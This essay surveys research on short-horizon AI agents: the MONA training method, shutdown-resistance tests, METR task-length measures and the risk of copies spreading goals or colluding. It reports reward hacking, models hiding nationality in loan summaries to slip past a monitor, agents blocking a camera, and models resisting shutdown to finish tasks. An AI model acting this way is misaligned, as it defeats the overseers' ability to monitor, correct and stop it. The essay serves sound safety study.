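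An AI that stays within its bound during training can still lose that bound during deployment. Redwood Research describes a deployment in which many copies of an AI work side by side and one adopts a long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task. That copy then has a reason to spread the goal to the others through memory files, shared code or messages. A copy that cares only about its current reward has no comparable reason to spread its own goal, so the long-term goal may eventually replace the short-term one, even if it arises only once. Redwood recommends that developers restrict communication between copies and keep auditing their goals throughout deployment.

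A bounded agent's indifference to what happens after its term seemed reassuring, but here it is a weakness. The agent will resist a change of goals that reduces its reward within the term, but it has no reason to resist one that takes effect afterwards.

Attempts to fix visible problems could also lengthen agents' planning horizons. Short-sighted agents tend to misbehave openly, because the current episode is their only chance. Redwood Research argues that if developers train against every case they notice, the agents that remain may misbehave only when they expect to get away with it, and such agents are likely to be more patient.

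### Where the missing motive is enough

The simplest version of the objection is that an agent will rewrite itself to care about a longer future. The agent's lack of a motive to do so fully answers only this version. The table applies the same argument to the six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Does the missing motive prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance gets cheaper | no | the reward at stake lies within the bound |
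| Unbounded successors | half | the agent doesn't seek them, but doesn't avoid them |
| Trade | no | payment arrives within the bound |
| Doubt about the clock | no | the agent thinks the extra time may count |
| Reasoning about other selves | no | the agent expects to gain now |
| Longer horizon from training | no | the agent doesn't have the intended bound |

Network delays come from distance, load and broken equipment, not from any incentive to exceed a limit, so last month's measurements are a reasonable guide to next month's delays. An attacker who floods a network does gain from delay, but an indulgent protocol stays safe even then. In contrast, four of the six mechanisms give the agent something to gain from exceeding its bound, and they become stronger as the agent becomes more skilled. A test in which a weak agent stays within its bound is therefore poor evidence about a stronger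 one.

Consensus protocols also rely on having many participants, and developers could similarly have copies of a bounded agent monitor one another. Redwood Research considers this promising for AIs that care only about their own reward in the current episode, because such a monitor has no obvious reason to cover for another copy. But the copies share weights and much of their reasoning, so an argument or a bribe that works on one may work on all of them and make them fail at the same time.

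## What trained systems show about short horizons and usefulness

One training method rewards each step on its own and leaves looking ahead to an overseer. It provides the most direct evidence on whether training for a short horizon produces a short-sighted agent, and on how useful that agent still is.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that take at least two steps, where an early step helps only because of what it makes possible later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because a reward at the end of an episode also reinforces the steps that led to it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) reinforces each action only with the reward for that same step,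 which amounts to a discount factor of γ = 0. That reward can include an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program. The model earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for writing a program that passed them, but none for writing tests that covered the whole problem. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If the right answer to all ten tests is yes, a program that always answers yes will pass.

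Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to write easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA models had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

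In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and it was about as high as a model can get without using nationality.

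The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA from the published data and added runs in which a trained classifier supplied the approval.

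| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The last column provides little evidence about safety, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. The column does show that good approval is not guaranteed. In the middle column, the approval came from a known policy that already did the task correctly.

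*MONA three month later* (2025), a follow-up post by Farquhar's team, reports that MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

### The cost of a one-step horizon

The Camera Dropbox agents show that a short horizon can make an agent less useful. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to do the task, and longer horizons brought the hack back. With random noise added to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack, but designers of a real system would not know in advance which horizons would work.

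A longer horizon doesn't always help, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which a one-step agent happens to take the better path and earns 91, while a two-step agent takes the other path and earns −91. For the same reason, a one-step agent can carry out the first half of a hack by accident if that half is rewarding in itself. They therefore could not prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks, although they consider accidental ones much less dangerous than planned ones.

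They expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat in most settings, because agents will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on monitoring for the time being and save MONA for much more capable systems.

None of these experiments included an off-switch, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, which would include a later shutdown. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The result is about what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out long-term aims a model acquires in other ways.

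### Short-sighted learners that became far-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to 0 does not ensure short-sighted behavior. Their agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and each reward depended on the current choice and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
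| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 now and takes away 1 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and agents trained with a standard method did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the first. They trained many agents in parallel and at regular intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even when the outer loop ranked them only by their reward for the latest step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying favored cooperators even though each agent's own training pushed it to defect. Each agent consisted of a single adjustable number and could not plan, so selection alone produced the behavior that looked far-sighted.

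Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer loop. With γ = 0 it estimates the average reward of each action. An agent that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defect after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, so cooperation looks about as good as defection. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though it stayed as high as 20% in some runs with small populations and frequent copying. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made the system accurate sooner and changed its users' interests faster.

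These are toy systems, but outer loops are easy to add by accident. A developer might train several versions of an agent with MONA and then keep the one whose month-long projects turned out best. This selects for effects far beyond a single step, whatever γ was in training.

### Shutdown tests within a single task

Most shutdown tests have interrupted a language model in the middle of its work. In the test that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of math problems. Partway through, a message said that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

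Instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction explicitly applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted the runs in which it accepted the shutdown immediately.

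| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is coming, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| In advance: allow the shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| In advance: shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% counts every response except immediate acceptance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early, so it is less alarming than it looks. The model's written reasoning suggested that the unfinished math problems caused the failures. In a third of them, the reasoning also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs once the priority was clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive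 does, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

A commenter on the post objected that this explanation concedes the main point. The commenter argued that a model that blocks a shutdown in order to finish its task is reasoning just as theories of shutdown resistance predict, and that an instruction that stops it in one case will not cover the next. The reply was that this differs from a general tendency to keep running whatever the task, for which the test gave no evidence.

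Training models not to care about later tasks would not stop them from resisting shutdown to finish the current one, because the reward at stake falls within their planning horizon. The models never resisted once the task was finished. Their behavior fits a horizon that ends with the task, but it fits equally well with models that follow the clearest instruction they have.

The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues support the same conclusion for newer models. Of six wordings of the shutdown request, the one that said the task had been cancelled, and so left nothing to finish, produced the least resistance in every setting. In recorded sessions with real software developers, models failed to comply with it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. When models did carry on, 12% to 26% of their responses, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request,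 and another 5% to 14% mentioned that the work was nearly done. A separate model assigned these labels based on what the models wrote, which may not be why they acted.

An agent that earns reward at every step has less to lose from a shutdown as its deadline approaches. Most software tasks are different, because a program that is 90% finished may be worth nothing, so the loss can stay large until the end. On one set of tasks that involve fixing bugs in existing software, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on a set of command-line tasks it peaked in the middle, and in the developers' sessions there was no clear trend.

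Compliance depended far more on whether models could verify the request than on its timing. On the command-line tasks, removing the means to check that a request was genuine raised non-compliance from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from zero to 23% for Claude Fable 5. In most of the additional cases, the models kept working. Some models also obeyed fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 that the researchers had hidden in files, so a high compliance rate can also mean that anyone can switch the agent off.

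All these models were pursuing goals given in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model with unwanted goals from training might resist more. They also note that their tests gave models no way to prevent a request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score.

### How long the tasks are getting

A planning horizon that ends with the task leaves an agent little to protect when the task is short, but agents' tasks are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly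 two hours for o3.

METR previously estimated that this length doubles every seven months, or roughly triples each year. An essay on its 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The essay forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses an updated set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, which is the range with the least data.

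A success rate of one half is also too low for most uses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for other rates:

length at success rate *p* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to two hours.

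The lengths that METR calls "time horizons" measure human working time, which an agent may compress into minutes. They are not planning horizons, and they don't show what the agent cares about. But the two are connected through how agents are trained. Developers who want an agent to finish a day's work will be inclined to reward it for the finished product. A bound at the end of the episode then covers the whole day, so everything the agent does that day can serve the final reward, including keeping itself switched on. This is Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown in practice.

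### Where the foresight can come from

Some critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that a short-sighted agent can do far-sighted work. They argue that if a system's plans reliably bring about chosen results years later, something must have reasoned about those years. Either the agent wasn't short-sighted, or the foresight came from somewhere else. In the second case, they say, the other source is either the dangerous part or not capable enough for the job.

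Evan Hubinger replies that an agent can think about the distant future without trying to influence it. An agent asked to forecast the housing market in 2040 has to reason about 2040, but it may only want to give a good answer today. If so, it has no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. The critics respond that an agent that imitates a far-sighted planner closely enough to be useful will also imitate the planner's deceptions. Hubinger accepts this and concludes that designers must pick something safe to imitate, such as a trusted person with far more time to think. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could make an accurate enough copy of such a person before less careful projects cause a disaster.

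A theorem in *MONA* settles part of this dispute by showing that short-sighted agents can, in principle, do far-sighted work. Suppose the overseer's approval for an action equals all the later reward that the best possible agent could still earn after it. An agent that maximizes the current reward plus this approval will then choose exactly as the best far-sighted agent would. The foresight comes from the approval, as the critics say it must.

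The theorem also shows that a short horizon guarantees little by itself. "Best" here means best according to the reward as written, including its flaws. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera raises the total reward from nearly 1 to nearly 2. An overseer who based approval on that reward alone would approve of blocking the camera, and a one-step agent would block it. An overseer who approved of whatever gets the job finished could likewise train a one-step agent to disable its off-switch.

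Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan experiment. They replaced the overseer's judgment of the first step with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The model again hid signals in its summaries by slanting them by nationality, because the fixed copy responded to the slant and made more accurate decisions. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

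This rule limits the agent to plans that an overseer can appreciate. That limit is weaker than it may seem, because recognizing a good plan is usually easier than producing one. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval reflects what an expert would go on to achieve after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent improves on the expert one step at a time, but it won't find a strategy that looks bad at every step until the strategy succeeds.

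Overseers could extend their foresight by consulting a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, but this brings back some of the danger. Traders might notice that an applicant's nationality is hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. *MONA three month later* therefore warns against using highly accurate predictors of this kind. The more an overseer relies on outside foresight, the harder it is to tell whether a person understood what they approved.

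People can also supply the foresight by dividing a long project into short tasks. The model from the formula above, which succeeds half the time on an eight-hour task, succeeds about 89% of the time on a one-hour task. Assuming failures are independent, a project made of eight one-hour tasks that must all succeed has only about a 39% chance of success if nobody checks the results in between, which is worse than leaving the project undivided. If a reviewer catches every failure and has the model retry the failed task once, the project's chance of success rises to about 91%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the reviewer, who has to recognize bad work an hour into the project, when its consequences may still be far off.

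Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise making each step the largest piece of work that the overseer can judge accurately, but smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For today's chatbots, a single reply often meets both conditions, and training on people's ratings of single replies already resembles MONA. For an agent that writes thousands of lines of code between reviews, both conditions may be hard to meet. MONA also offers no protection against cheating within a step. In the programming experiment, for example, a model could still write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer.

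Dividing a project among many short-sighted agents also assumes that they work separately. In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated. Bounded agents can gain by trading with each other, so the reviewers would have to check what the agents exchange as well as the work each one submits.
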